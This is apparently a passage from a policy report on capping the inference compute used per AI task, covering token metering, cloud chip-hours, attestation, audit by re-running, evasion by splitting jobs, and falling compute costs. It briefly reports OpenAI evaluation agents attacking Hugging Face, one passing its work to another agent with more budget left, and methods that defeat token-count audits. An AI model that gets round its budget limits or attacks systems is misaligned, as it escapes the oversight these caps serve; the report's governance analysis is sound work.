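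Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and about $400,000 of credits for AI analysis, reconstructing what had happened. They worked from some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimated from this that the agents in the transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because most transcripts were missing small parts, the investigators believe they had only a little over 90% of the activity. None of the transcripts recorded when actions took place. Showing whose work a message changed is also harder than finding out who wrote it. With this much access, investigators can largely work out who contributed to a joint project, but far too slowly for a provider to stop the project when it reaches a cap.

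### What providers already record

Providers already collect much of the data needed for a per-task count. The four that Ansari examined (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) all report token use for each call and list cached tokens and reasoning tokens separately. Customers can also group their calls. In September 2024, for example, Anthropic introduced workspaces, which let a company track usage and set spending limits by project.

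Trace logs contain more detail. By default, Claude Code and Codex save a log of every session, including the time of each event and the tokens each call used. Zhu and colleagues built their dataset from these logs. An operator could use similar logs to add up the tokens used in a run that spans two days and two employees, as long as the logs contain something that links the sessions.

An agent identifier, a label that shows which agent made a call or took an action, could provide that link. Anthropic cites a 2024 assessment by Chan and colleagues of such identifiers and activity logs. For a per-task cap, each sub-agent would need its own label and that of the agent that started it, and saved notes would have to carry the label into the next session. For his survey of ways to govern inference, Ansari considered a related mechanism that records how one agent delegates work to another. He left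 it out because it had at most one academic source and none of the four providers offered it.

Anthropic and Google sign parts of their models' reasoning. When a customer sends the reasoning back in a later call, the provider can check that its model wrote it and that nobody has changed it. This helps show that two calls belong to the same transcript. Ansari notes that outsiders can't verify these signatures, which also don't connect a sub-agent's transcript to the main agent's.

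Some providers also let customers set a token budget for a piece of work. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that shows the model a running countdown of its remaining tokens, counting those used for reasoning and tool results. The budget covers one request, meaning all the work up to the point where the model waits for a person to respond. It is advisory and helps the model finish neatly before the tokens run out.

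*Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a firmer limit in Anthropic's Managed Agents service. The customer sets a maximum cost for a session, and the session pauses when the combined cost of all its threads reaches that limit. If the booking company's 20 sub-agents ran as threads in Monday's session, they would share one budget with the main agent. This is technically close to a per-task cap, but the customer can raise or remove the limit. The limit is also in dollars, and Tuesday's session would start with a new budget.

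### Rules for a workable count

Accounting rules proposed for training could settle some of the disputes about inference. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) recommend counting everything a developer spends on a project, including discarded experiments. For an agent run, this rule would count all 20 versions of the date code no matter who chose among them, a more sensible result than extending Aguirre's rule would give.

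Casper and colleagues would exclude the compute behind open resources that a developer gets for free, unless the same developer released them recently. One reason is that nobody can reliably trace that compute. The exclusion would also keep the compute counted toward a task from growing without end. If an agent downloads a public software library, the compute behind the library wouldn't count toward the agent's task, even if another AI wrote the library last year. The compute behind private results from another agent in the same company would count.

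They would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as safety tests, so that developers have no reason to skip it. This rule also transfers badly to agent runs, because it covers only activities that don't improve capability and few checks there would qualify. For example, a sub-agent that looks for security flaws in the date code makes the result safer but also makes the agent more likely to succeed.

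They also want developers to submit itemised reports that explain any estimates and exemptions. For the booking job, the report could list the main agent, the sub-agents, the cached text and Tuesday's session separately. A regulator who disagreed with one item could change it without recalculating the rest.

With these rules, a usable definition of a task would be all the inference that agents run for a goal set by a person, including sub-agents, discarded attempts, private results from other agents and later sessions continuing the work. The task would end when a person accepts the result or sets a different goal. The hospital's archive is therefore one task, however many documents it contains. If each token counts once per transcript and shared text counts once per run, the booking job comes to 3.8 × 10^17 FLOP.

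The weak point of this definition is the goal, which a provider usually can't see. "Replace the date code" is clear enough, but "keep our software working" could cover years of unrelated repairs. Customers set the goals and run the scaffolds, so they are best placed to say which calls served which goal. A regulator would therefore depend on their records for most agent runs outside a provider's own products.

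## Who can measure inference compute, and can the measurement be trusted?

The company that runs a model can count tokens, and the cloud company that rents out the chips can count chip-hours. In principle, a chip could also count its own operations. Only the token count comes close to measuring the compute used on a single task, and outsiders mostly have to take these figures on trust.

### Token counts at the model provider

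When a customer's software calls a model, the provider returns a usage record with the answer. Anthropic's records, for example, list new input tokens, tokens written to the cache, tokens read from the cache, output tokens and how many of the output tokens were reasoning. A regulator could estimate compute from such a record. Suppose a call to a model with 10^11 active parameters has 4,000 new input tokens, 96,000 tokens read from the cache and 6,000 output tokens. The chips had to process only the 10,000 new input and output tokens, which takes about 2 × 10^15 FLOP.

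All four providers in Ansari's survey produce records of this kind, so he expects they could comply quickly if a regulator required such records. But the compute estimate depends on the number of active parameters, which companies often keep secret. The records can also miss some computation. Providers can speed up a large model by having a small one draft the next few tokens, which the large one accepts or rejects. The drafting takes computation that a count of the final tokens leaves out. Ansari considered a mechanism to account for the small model's work, but none of the four providers offered one.

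Customers can't check the counts either, because much of what they pay for is hidden. OpenAI's reasoning models return only a summary of their reasoning, but the company bills for all of it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) proposes estimating the number of hidden tokens from the question and the answer. *CoIn* (2025) has the provider divide the reasoning into blocks and commit to them with cryptographic hashes. An auditor then checks whether a sample of the blocks is relevant to the answer. In the paper's tests, this method detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time.

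Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, defeated both methods. Against the hashed blocks, they submitted many copies of the genuine reasoning, which raised the token count by 1,469% on average without detection, enough to turn a $100 bill into $1,569. An auditor could reject exact duplicates, but adding a few tokens to each copy evaded that check and still allowed inflation of 687%. The estimation method learns from data the provider supplies, which they exploited to inflate counts by 247%. They also beat a statistical audit in which the user can see all the reasoning. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, which let them overstate the count by 51%.

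A provider that bills by the token gains by overstating usage, but a cap would give it a reason to understate usage if it wanted to keep a good customer under the legal limit. Hoque and colleagues measured only overstatement, but the weakness they identify, that the provider supplies the evidence, applies equally to understatement. Bills would help a little, because a provider that underreported tokens would have to undercharge or keep two sets of books. For agents, the number of calls matters too, and *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns that a provider could misstate that as well.

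### Chip-hours at the cloud provider

If a customer runs its own software on rented chips, the cloud provider may never see the tokens, but it knows which chips the customer had and for how long. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that cloud providers use this information to report the compute of large customers twice a year, to the American government or to accredited auditors, to help enforce export controls. Compute would be calculated by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and running time, as the European Commission's guidelines do for training.

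Suppose a customer rents a server with eight H100s for 72 hours, or 259,200 seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At 50% utilisation, the total is

9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 × 259,200 × 8 = 1.03 × 10^21 FLOP,

which is enough for about five billion tokens from a model with 10^11 active parameters. At 5% utilisation, it is only enough for about half a billion. The customer pays the same rent either way. If a cap allowed a billion tokens per task, the bill couldn't show whether the customer had used half the allowance or five times the allowance.

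If a provider can't measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald would let it assume a standard figure or infer one from power use. The provider would also compare the jobs it reports with the hours it billed, which could reveal an unreported job but not a wrong utilisation figure.

Cloud companies already collect the necessary records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network use among the data they keep for commercial reasons, and rates this kind of monitoring as deployable now. But nobody yet audits compute this way for export controls. Avellar and Grunewald expect such audits to have medium effectiveness, meaning a sophisticated actor could evade them. An outside auditor could compare the logs with the bills, but the cloud provider produces both and could falsify them.

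Cloud records also contain little information about individual tasks. According to Ansari, software that monitors power and network use can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, at least when nobody is trying to fool it, but it can't distinguish one inference job from another. If the cloud's customer is a model provider, the record shows only the combined total for all of that provider's users.

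### Meters, attestation and power readings

A chip that counted its own operations would remove the need to guess its utilisation. The H100 already has counters that can do this, but they are debugging tools and don't resist tampering. Ansari describes better-protected designs. In one, thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. When the allowance runs out, the block disables part of the chip until a regulator issues a new cryptographic licence. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that goes into or out of the AI chip.

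These designs would limit each chip rather than each task. One chip may handle requests from dozens of customers, and an expired licence would stop them all. A large task may also use many chips. Ansari found no working prototypes. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years.

Attestation is closer to practical use. Some chips, including the H100, can run software in a protected area meant to keep out even the machine's owner. The chip uses a key built in by the manufacturer to sign a statement of which software is running, and an outsider can check the signature. If the software includes a token counter, the outsider has some reason to trust the count. But the signature doesn't cover work done on other machines.

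Ansari rated attestation differently in two papers. In April 2026, he wrote that it needed more research before regulators could rely on it. Researchers had repeatedly broken earlier protected areas on ordinary processors, and the AI chips he reviewed couldn't yet protect a job that ran on several chips at once. In September, he estimated that attested inference was only about two to three years away, because cloud companies already sell much of the underlying hardware. None of the providers he surveyed offered attested inference to customers who call their models. The ratings seem to differ because the earlier one is about whether attestation would withstand a determined attacker, and the later one is about when companies could offer it.

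Power meters are much simpler, and an inspector can read one without seeing any software. A data centre's electricity use roughly shows how hard its chips are working, but an inspector can't tell AI from other heavy computing by power use alone. In April, Ansari knew of no published study of how often power-based detection of AI training raises false alarms. No provider in his later survey measures energy per request, an idea he rates as speculative.

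### Re-running a sample of the work

An auditor can test an operator's records by repeating some of the work. The operator records every job, including its inputs and outputs. The auditor picks jobs at random, runs them again on trusted machines and compares the results. If 1% of the records are false and the auditor repeats 300 jobs, the chance of picking at least one false record is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%.

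The comparison is difficult because the same model can give slightly different results each time it runs on the same input. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip processes together in a batch. An operator who secretly changed the software or added a request to the batch could blame any mismatch on rounding.

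Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of this variation isn't random. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when the type of chip, the software set-up and the batch size were the same, except in a few software routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicts every bit of a small model's results on several Nvidia chips, so an auditor may not need the operator's hardware. Most of what the auditor has to know stays fixed while the model runs, so the operator would only need to record the batch size each time.

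This still wouldn't expose every hidden request. In Cankaya's tests, going from four requests to five sometimes left the result for the first request unchanged. Batch size also had no effect on the result when a model was reading inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens. An operator could try to hide extra work in these cases.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) instead tolerates the rounding differences and compares a provider's output with what a trusted copy of the model would produce from the same random seed. This leaves the provider little room to deviate and adds nothing to its costs. Cankaya objects that statistical checks can limit but not eliminate what an operator hides in the outputs.

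Re-running jobs checks only the work that an operator has declared. To look for undeclared work, an inspector could use compute accounting, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes. The inspector estimates all the computation in a data centre, for instance with sensors outside the chips, and checks that the declared jobs account for nearly all of it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain how an operator could use this method to rule out a secret training run, by showing that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for one. They think this would be hard between rival countries, partly because both would have to trust the data centre that repeats the work.

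Their argument doesn't apply to a per-task cap, because a single task uses so little compute. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 H100s and declares work that used 30% of their peak capacity over 30 days. If the inspector can't rule out that the chips ran at 50%, up to 5 × 10^23 FLOP could be unexplained. That is about a twentieth of the European training threshold, but it is enough for roughly 2,600 runs of a billion tokens each.

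### Ansari's ratings

Ansari's September survey covers twenty mechanisms for governing inference: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. He used academic papers and the providers' documentation as of May 2026, and covered Amazon in less detail than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He rated each mechanism's readiness on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and chose the more cautious rating when in doubt. He rated fifteen "currently deployable", meaning that a major provider already has a commercial product the mechanism could build on.

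He then judged how well each mechanism would work against developers, operators, users and people who modify models, at three levels of resources. Thirteen are adequate against a user with few resources. None is adequate against a state-level operator, which can run models on its own hardware. These are his ratings for the mechanisms most relevant to a compute cap:

| Mechanism | Readiness | Against a state-level operator |
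|---|---|---|
| Token records for each request | Deployable | Inadequate |
| Separate counts of cached and reasoning tokens | Deployable | Inadequate |
| Energy and cost per request | Speculative | Inadequate |
| Attestation by protected hardware | Near-term | Partial |
| Cryptographic proof of each computation | Requires R&D | Inadequate |
| Hardware certificate for each output | Requires R&D | Inadequate |
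| Signed reasoning and tool calls | Deployable | Partial |
| Provider quotas | Deployable | Partial |
| Suspending access | Deployable | Inadequate |

The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked the readiness ratings of seven randomly chosen mechanisms. The second rater agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Ansari reports an agreement score of 0.74 (Cohen's kappa, weighted by the size of the disagreements), which researchers usually call substantial. Without the weighting, the score falls to 0.53. With only seven mechanisms, neither score is very informative.

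A mechanism can be "currently deployable" before a regulator could rely on it. A usage record only has to be good enough for billing. A regulator would also need to know that the records are complete and unaltered, and that every company converts tokens to FLOP in the same way. Ansari separates readiness from assurance. For example, he counts reports of capability tests as deployable even though no provider signs the results in a way that outsiders can verify.

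His partial credit for quotas against a state-level operator also seems generous for this purpose. He gives it because such an operator would still need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but a state that wants to break into one network doesn't need that scale.

### Quotas and hard budgets

Provider quotas are the limits on inference that customers already face. According to Ansari, Anthropic's Tier 1 customers could send 30,000 input tokens per minute in May 2026. Over 72 hours, that allows

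30,000 × 60 × 72 = 129.6 million input tokens.

Customers in Tier 4 could send up to 10 million input tokens per minute, or about 43 billion in 72 hours. That is far more than the 100 million tokens Claude Opus 4.6 used to get halfway through AISI's simulated attack. A per-minute quota doesn't track a job's total use. It also applies to a whole organisation, so a company with hundreds of small jobs may reach it while someone with one long job never does.

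To stop a run at a fixed token budget, a provider would need a running total that includes every sub-agent. It would also have to reserve tokens before each call, because nobody knows in advance how long the model's output will be. Suppose a run has one million tokens left, and 20 sub-agents check the total at the same moment. If each then makes a call that uses 200,000 tokens, the run goes over its budget by three million. If the provider instead reserves 200,000 tokens for each call, it can let five calls through and hold the other fifteen. It then returns any unused tokens to the budget.

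The provider also has to decide what happens to unfinished work. An agent that stops halfway through changing a database could leave it unusable, so the scaffold needs a warning and enough tokens to save or undo the changes. Anthropic's Managed Agents service can already pause a session at a shared cost limit, but the customer can raise that limit. Providers can also suspend a customer's access, but this is a poor way to enforce a per-task cap because it stops the customer's other work too.

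### Models that AI companies run for themselves

AI companies also run models for their own staff, which generates no customer bills. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were part of OpenAI's own evaluation. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reports that companies sometimes use new models internally for a long time before releasing them, and may eventually keep their most advanced models to themselves. Outsiders can at least observe a released model, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators have no reliable way to independently find out which systems a company runs internally or how it uses them.

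A company can count its staff's tokens the same way it counts its customers', but nobody outside the company has a second record to check the staff count against. A regulator could try to estimate internal use by subtraction. Suppose a company's chips perform 10^26 FLOP in a quarter, and the company attributes 6 × 10^25 to training and 3 × 10^25 to customers. That leaves 10^25 for internal use. But if the training figure is accurate only to within 30%, the tolerance in the European Commission's guidelines, it could be off by 1.8 × 10^25, which is more than the internal use the regulator is trying to measure.

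Current disclosure rules don't fill this gap. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds no standard procedure for reporting on models in internal use. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to describe how they have used a model, including to develop other models, but they could do so without giving a compute total. California and New York require summaries about catastrophic risk, which developers could also write without measuring inference compute.

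### What metering reveals about users

A provider can record token counts, times, accounts and models without anyone reading a prompt. Cloud providers can do the same with chip-hours. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud providers to set warnings at certain fractions of a regulatory threshold without looking at a customer's data or code. Even these figures can be sensitive, because a sudden jump in a law firm's usage could alert a rival to a large case.

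Usage figures can't show what a run was for or whether two sets of calls served the same goal. To find out, someone has to read the prompts or trust the customer. Re-running a job also requires the original input, which the provider may no longer have. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none of their content. An auditor who came twice a year would probably find that most of the inputs had been deleted.

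Protected hardware could ease this conflict by re-running a job and showing the auditor only whether the results match. Cryptographic proofs could also verify a computation without revealing its inputs, but for the largest models they are still orders of magnitude too slow and expensive for commercial use. Ansari thinks monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. Whether privacy law permits monitoring as detailed as enforcement would need is unsettled and varies between countries. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) warns that hardware for monitoring the developers of the largest models could also enable unreasonable surveillance of people who use the same chips for legitimate work.

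## Can a cap be avoided, and how long does it keep its force?

A per-task cap has two weaknesses that better metering can't fix. People can avoid it by splitting a job into pieces or by running a model on chips that no regulator monitors. It also limits capability less over time, even if everyone obeys it, because newer models need less compute to get the same result.

### Splitting a job to stay below the limit

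American banks have to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Some customers responded by spreading their money over several accounts or days to avoid a report. This is called structuring, and it is now a crime in itself under American law. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, expect some AI developers to try the same thing if cloud companies have to report large computing jobs. They also write that nobody enforced the banking rule from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then led to a sharp rise in reports and more evasion by customers.

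Nearly all research on structuring in AI is about training. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes three forms. A developer can train a model in stages on different accounts, each starting from the weights the last one produced. It can train on several clouds at once and combine the results as it goes. Or it can disguise a training run as something else, such as a weather simulation. A customer could get around a cap on inference more simply, by dividing its attempts among several accounts or by stopping an agent at the limit and continuing the work elsewhere.

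A per-task cap is easier to evade by splitting work across providers than a threshold on training compute, because the jobs are much smaller. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that hardly anyone could hide a frontier training run this way. Each new generation of models takes roughly ten times the training compute of the last. If a threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would have to spread the next one over more than ten cloud providers, and it would struggle to find that many with enough chips. By contrast, the 100-million-token run that got Claude Opus 4.6 halfway through AISI's simulated attack would cost $1,000 at the assumed price of $10 per million tokens. Split ten ways, it would be a $100 order for each provider, which is small for any of them.

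### Why inference is easier to split than training

When a developer trains one model on several groups of chips, each group trains its own copy on different data and then has to share the resulting updates with the other groups. In the standard method, the groups exchange an amount of data about equal to the model's size after every batch of training text. For a model with 10^11 parameters stored at two bytes each, that is 200 gigabytes per batch.

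Newer methods cut this traffic by a factor of about 500. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, which was trained over the internet on chips in different parts of the world that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. So far, models trained this way have done worse on benchmarks than others of similar size, though it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the method.

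Independent attempts at a problem don't need to synchronise. Each one needs a copy of the question and returns an answer. A 100,000-token transcript is less than a megabyte of text, and an attempt that fails doesn't have to send anything back.

Take a task that a model solves in 1% of attempts. With a cap of 46 attempts, one account has a 37% chance of success. Ten accounts with the same cap have a combined chance of

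1 − 0.63^10 = 99%,

which is what a single account would get from 460 attempts. The cap has then achieved nothing except to make someone open nine more accounts.

A long chain of reasoning is harder to split because each step depends on the ones before. The operator can't divide the chain among ten accounts and run them at the same time. It can only stop at the limit and continue elsewhere. If it moves the whole transcript, the new provider has to process all of it again, which uses some of the new allowance, and doesn't receive any reasoning that the first provider kept hidden.

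If the operator moves only a set of notes, it loses more. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 dropped 45 points when it could carry forward only its notes, which gives a rough idea of how much. The loss won't always be that large. In the July 2026 incident, one of the OpenAI agents passed its work to another agent with more budget left, and the group did a lot with it.

Structuring would therefore weaken a cap most on jobs that allow many independent attempts and a reliable check of each one, such as some kinds of hacking.

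### Identifying customers and comparing records

The usual answer to structuring is to make providers find out who their customers are, which banks call "know your customer". In Egan and Heim's version, cloud providers would verify a company's registration, its directors and the people who ultimately own it. They would also ask what the compute is for, keep records, and report customers who match a high-risk profile. Egan and Heim designed the scheme for frontier model development and left out inference at deployment.

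Identity checks work best inside one company, because a provider can see all its own accounts. It probably already looks for customers who pose as several people to get around its terms of service. To check identities across companies, someone has to compare their customer lists. Competitors who exchange information about customers may break American antitrust law, so Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance or Congress to pass an exemption. They are somewhat reassured by an earlier official statement that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cyber threats would be unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Private set intersection, a cryptographic technique, could also help, because it lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others.

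Seferis and Fist explain how to use such records to detect a split training run. The provider records each job's total operations, its speed and the data traffic between its machines, and flags any job that could be training. For each customer, it then adds up the operations of flagged jobs that ran one after another and, separately, of those that ran side by side and exchanged a lot of data. If either total is above the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough for a frontier run, an inspector examines the jobs more closely. A customer gains little by disguising a run with fake activity, since this can only increase the recorded compute.

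They conclude that the method would probably work unless the parallel parts of a run can proceed almost independently. They think governments should watch for that possibility in training. Repeated attempts at a problem normally run this way, so a check on data traffic would find no linked parts to add together.

The method also has to record jobs far smaller than the legal threshold, or it would miss the pieces of a split job. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest recording everything above 10^24, or 1% of that. If regulators capped each task at 100 million tokens, the same proportion would require providers to compare records of every job above a million tokens, which cost about $10.

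Egan and Heim can use a simpler approach because they expect most customers to use far less compute than the threshold, a few to use far more, and hardly any to be close to it. Coding agents show no sign of such a gap. The sessions Zhu and colleagues collected cost from under a dollar to well over a hundred, so a cap of a few hundred dollars would be not far above what many legitimate users spend.

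The defence against structuring also fails if customers can pass off training as some other kind of work, because each cloud provider then records the job under the wrong heading. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) looks for a physical sign of training that is hard to fake, the extra energy used by the backward pass. Inference has no backward pass, and a run within the cap does the same kind of arithmetic as one of ten pieces of a run that exceeds it, so no sensor could tell them apart.

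Even if the providers matched every customer, they would know that one company has accounts with four of them, which is common and legal, but not whether the calls on those accounts serve one task. A determined actor can also defeat the matching. Avellar and Grunewald note that sophisticated buyers could set up or acquire front companies whose declared business would justify heavy compute use. Caputo expects any attempt to govern compute in general to be more intrusive than counting pretraining compute, because someone has to learn what the compute is for. He also expects it to work less well, given the advances in distributed computing.

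Customers can also avoid a cap by using a provider abroad. Heim and colleagues propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering. They warn that some countries might compete for business with lax rules, as Ireland did with low corporate taxes. The United States and its allies could export advanced chips only to countries that join, though at some risk to their own chip industry. Even national rules are incomplete. According to Avellar and Grunewald, American export controls did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud as of July 2026, although a bill before Congress would allow such regulation.

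### Open-weight models on private hardware

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own chips has no provider to count the tokens, check their identity or stop the run. The cap may still apply in law, but nobody can enforce it. How much this matters depends on how good the open models are and how much hardware they need.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. The gap differs between tasks and may have changed since. With a gap of that size, a cap on commercial providers covers all use of a given capability for only a short time, until open-weight models match it.

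An operator outside the cap can also make up for a weaker model with more inference. Suppose a closed model solves a task in 10% of attempts, an open one solves it in 1%, and the cap allows ten attempts. A customer who obeys the cap has a 65% chance of solving the task at least once with the closed model, while someone who makes 460 attempts with the open model has a 99% chance.

The hardware has to hold all the weights in memory, including those that are inactive for a given token. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 10^12 parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, so a server with eight H100s can hold it and have 140 gigabytes left for the text in progress. If 10^11 of the parameters are active for each token, the server can process about half a billion tokens in 72 hours, even at 5% utilisation. That is five times what Opus 4.6 used in its longer runs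 at AISI's simulated attack.

Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing a model's weights doesn't give everyone its full capability. Running a model at scale takes specialised chips, which are mostly in large data centres and cost more than most people can afford, so governments can still intervene there. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) makes the related point that heavy inference may drive users to the cloud, where providers can check who they are. Both arguments hold for someone who wants to run thousands of agents or serve many users, but they are much weaker for a group that has one target and can buy one server.

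Even large-scale use may one day be possible without a data centre. Kryś and colleagues report that developers are working on ways to run models across many people's machines, with no central operator. If they succeed, there may be no company for a regulator to approach and nobody who can switch the system off.

### How small a facility can inspectors find?

An international agreement could require owners to register their chips, and inspectors could then look for any that are missing. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how well this would work for sites of different sizes. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and ordinary buildings that small rarely have such equipment, so it stands out in satellite images.

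The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like the equipment on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

Electricity records have the same problem. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one. But it has 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the load of a hundred H100s, and millions of ordinary businesses also use about 0.1 megawatts. An eight-chip server uses less than a tenth of that.

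Sales records are more comprehensive. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million without a known owner. That is a small share of the total, but enough to fill 125,000 servers of the size described above.

All this assumes that owners don't try to conceal their sites. If they do, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. On the other hand, their figure for what is detectable is based on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

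The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty, is more optimistic about a related problem. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), published on MIRI's website, considers developers who spread a training run over many sites, each too small to need registration. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a combination of methods makes such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret. One reason is that the sites have to communicate, so inspectors who find one may find evidence that leads them to the rest. This reason does not apply to a single server running a downloaded model, which does not need to communicate with other sites.

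Governments would probably do better to track chips from the factory onward. Only a few companies make the essential parts, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect this tracking to keep working even when small amounts of compute come to matter. But it would not cover the millions of chips already sold, and they leave consumer graphics cards, which can run smaller models, out of their analysis.

### The same result for less compute

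In 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.52 per puzzle, a result that ARC Prize verified. It scored higher than the o3 preview did in either its cheaper or its expensive setting in December 2024, at a fiftieth of the cost of the first and less than an eight-thousandth of the cost of the second.

These figures are prices, but a cap in FLOP limits computation. At the assumed $10 per million tokens, $0.52 pays for 52,000 tokens, while o3 used 335,000 per puzzle in its cheaper setting. On that assumption, the fiftyfold fall in cost comes from using about one-sixth as many tokens at about one-eighth the price per token. Only the drop in tokens would certainly matter under a cap in FLOP. The lower price could reflect a smaller model, which needs fewer FLOP per token, or cheaper chips and thinner margins, which don't change the FLOP. Google doesn't publish the model's size,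 so outsiders can't tell. Developers had also had more than a year to prepare their models for puzzles of this kind, so the cost may have fallen much faster than it has for other tasks.

Broader estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could reach a given score. That price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The fastest declines were the most recent, so it was unclear whether they would last.

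Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, compared the cost of running whole benchmarks, which also depends on how many tokens each model uses. They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open models, where competition keeps margins low, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining decline was a factor of about 3 per year.

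The last figure is the most relevant to a cap in FLOP, though it is inferred from prices rather than counted directly. It happens to match the estimate Seferis and Fist use for training, where the compute needed for a given capability also falls to about a third each year. A cap in dollars would loosen faster than one in FLOP, because cheaper chips and lower margins would let customers buy more computation with the same allowance.

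Suppose the compute needed for a given result falls fivefold each year. A result that takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP today, such as a 100-million-token agent run, would take 4 × 10^18 next year and 1.6 × 10^17 after three years. A cap left unchanged for those three years would then permit results that once needed 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times the cap. The factor would be 27 if the compute needed fell threefold each year, and 1,000 if it fell tenfold.

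The same arithmetic gives how long a fixed cap will block a particular result. If the result now requires X times as much compute as the cap allows, and that requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the cap blocks it for log(X) / log(r) years.

| Compute the result needs today | Need falls 3× a year | Need falls 5× a year | Need falls 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the cap | 8 months | 5 months | 4 months |
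| 10 times the cap | 25 months | 17 months | 12 months |
| 100 times the cap | 50 months | 34 months | 24 months |

A cap set just below the compute a dangerous run needs would therefore last only a few months. To last two years or more, it would have to be 10 to 100 times lower, and it would then affect far more of today's ordinary work.

The decline is also less smooth than the formula suggests. If a new model solves a task in 10% of attempts and the last one solved it in 1%, the number of attempts needed falls tenfold on the day the new model is released. A cap on inference would also give developers a reason to speed up the decline, since a model doesn't have to work out under the cap what it has already learned in training.

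### A cap that tightens over time

A regulator could lower the cap each year. If the compute needed for a given task falls fivefold a year, a cap of 10^19 FLOP would have to drop to 8 × 10^16 after three years to stay equally restrictive. For a model with 10^11 active parameters, this would reduce the limit from 50 million tokens per task to 400,000, about three times the number of tokens in the ten calls used to fix the booking system's date bug.

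A schedule written into law would have to guess the rate in advance. If it assumed a fivefold yearly decline and the true figure was threefold, the cap would be 4.6 times stricter than necessary after three years. If the true figure was tenfold, it would be eight times too loose. Either error would grow until someone corrected it. A regulator could partly correct it by running the same set of dangerous tasks on each new model, recording how much compute they take, and setting the next cap from the results. But the regulator could only measure models it knew about and had access to.

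Most authors leave the adjustment to a standing body. Egan and Heim want government to review their reporting threshold regularly with industry, and suggest that an advisory council could set up a working group of experts from companies, universities and government. They point out that a threshold might also need to rise if society gets better at coping with the risks. They recommend bringing in outside experts because the companies know far more about the technology than the regulator does, and could otherwise end up writing their own rules. Seferis and Fist also expect to revise the numbers in their detection method regularly but keep the method itself. Aguirre would give the job to an international agency.

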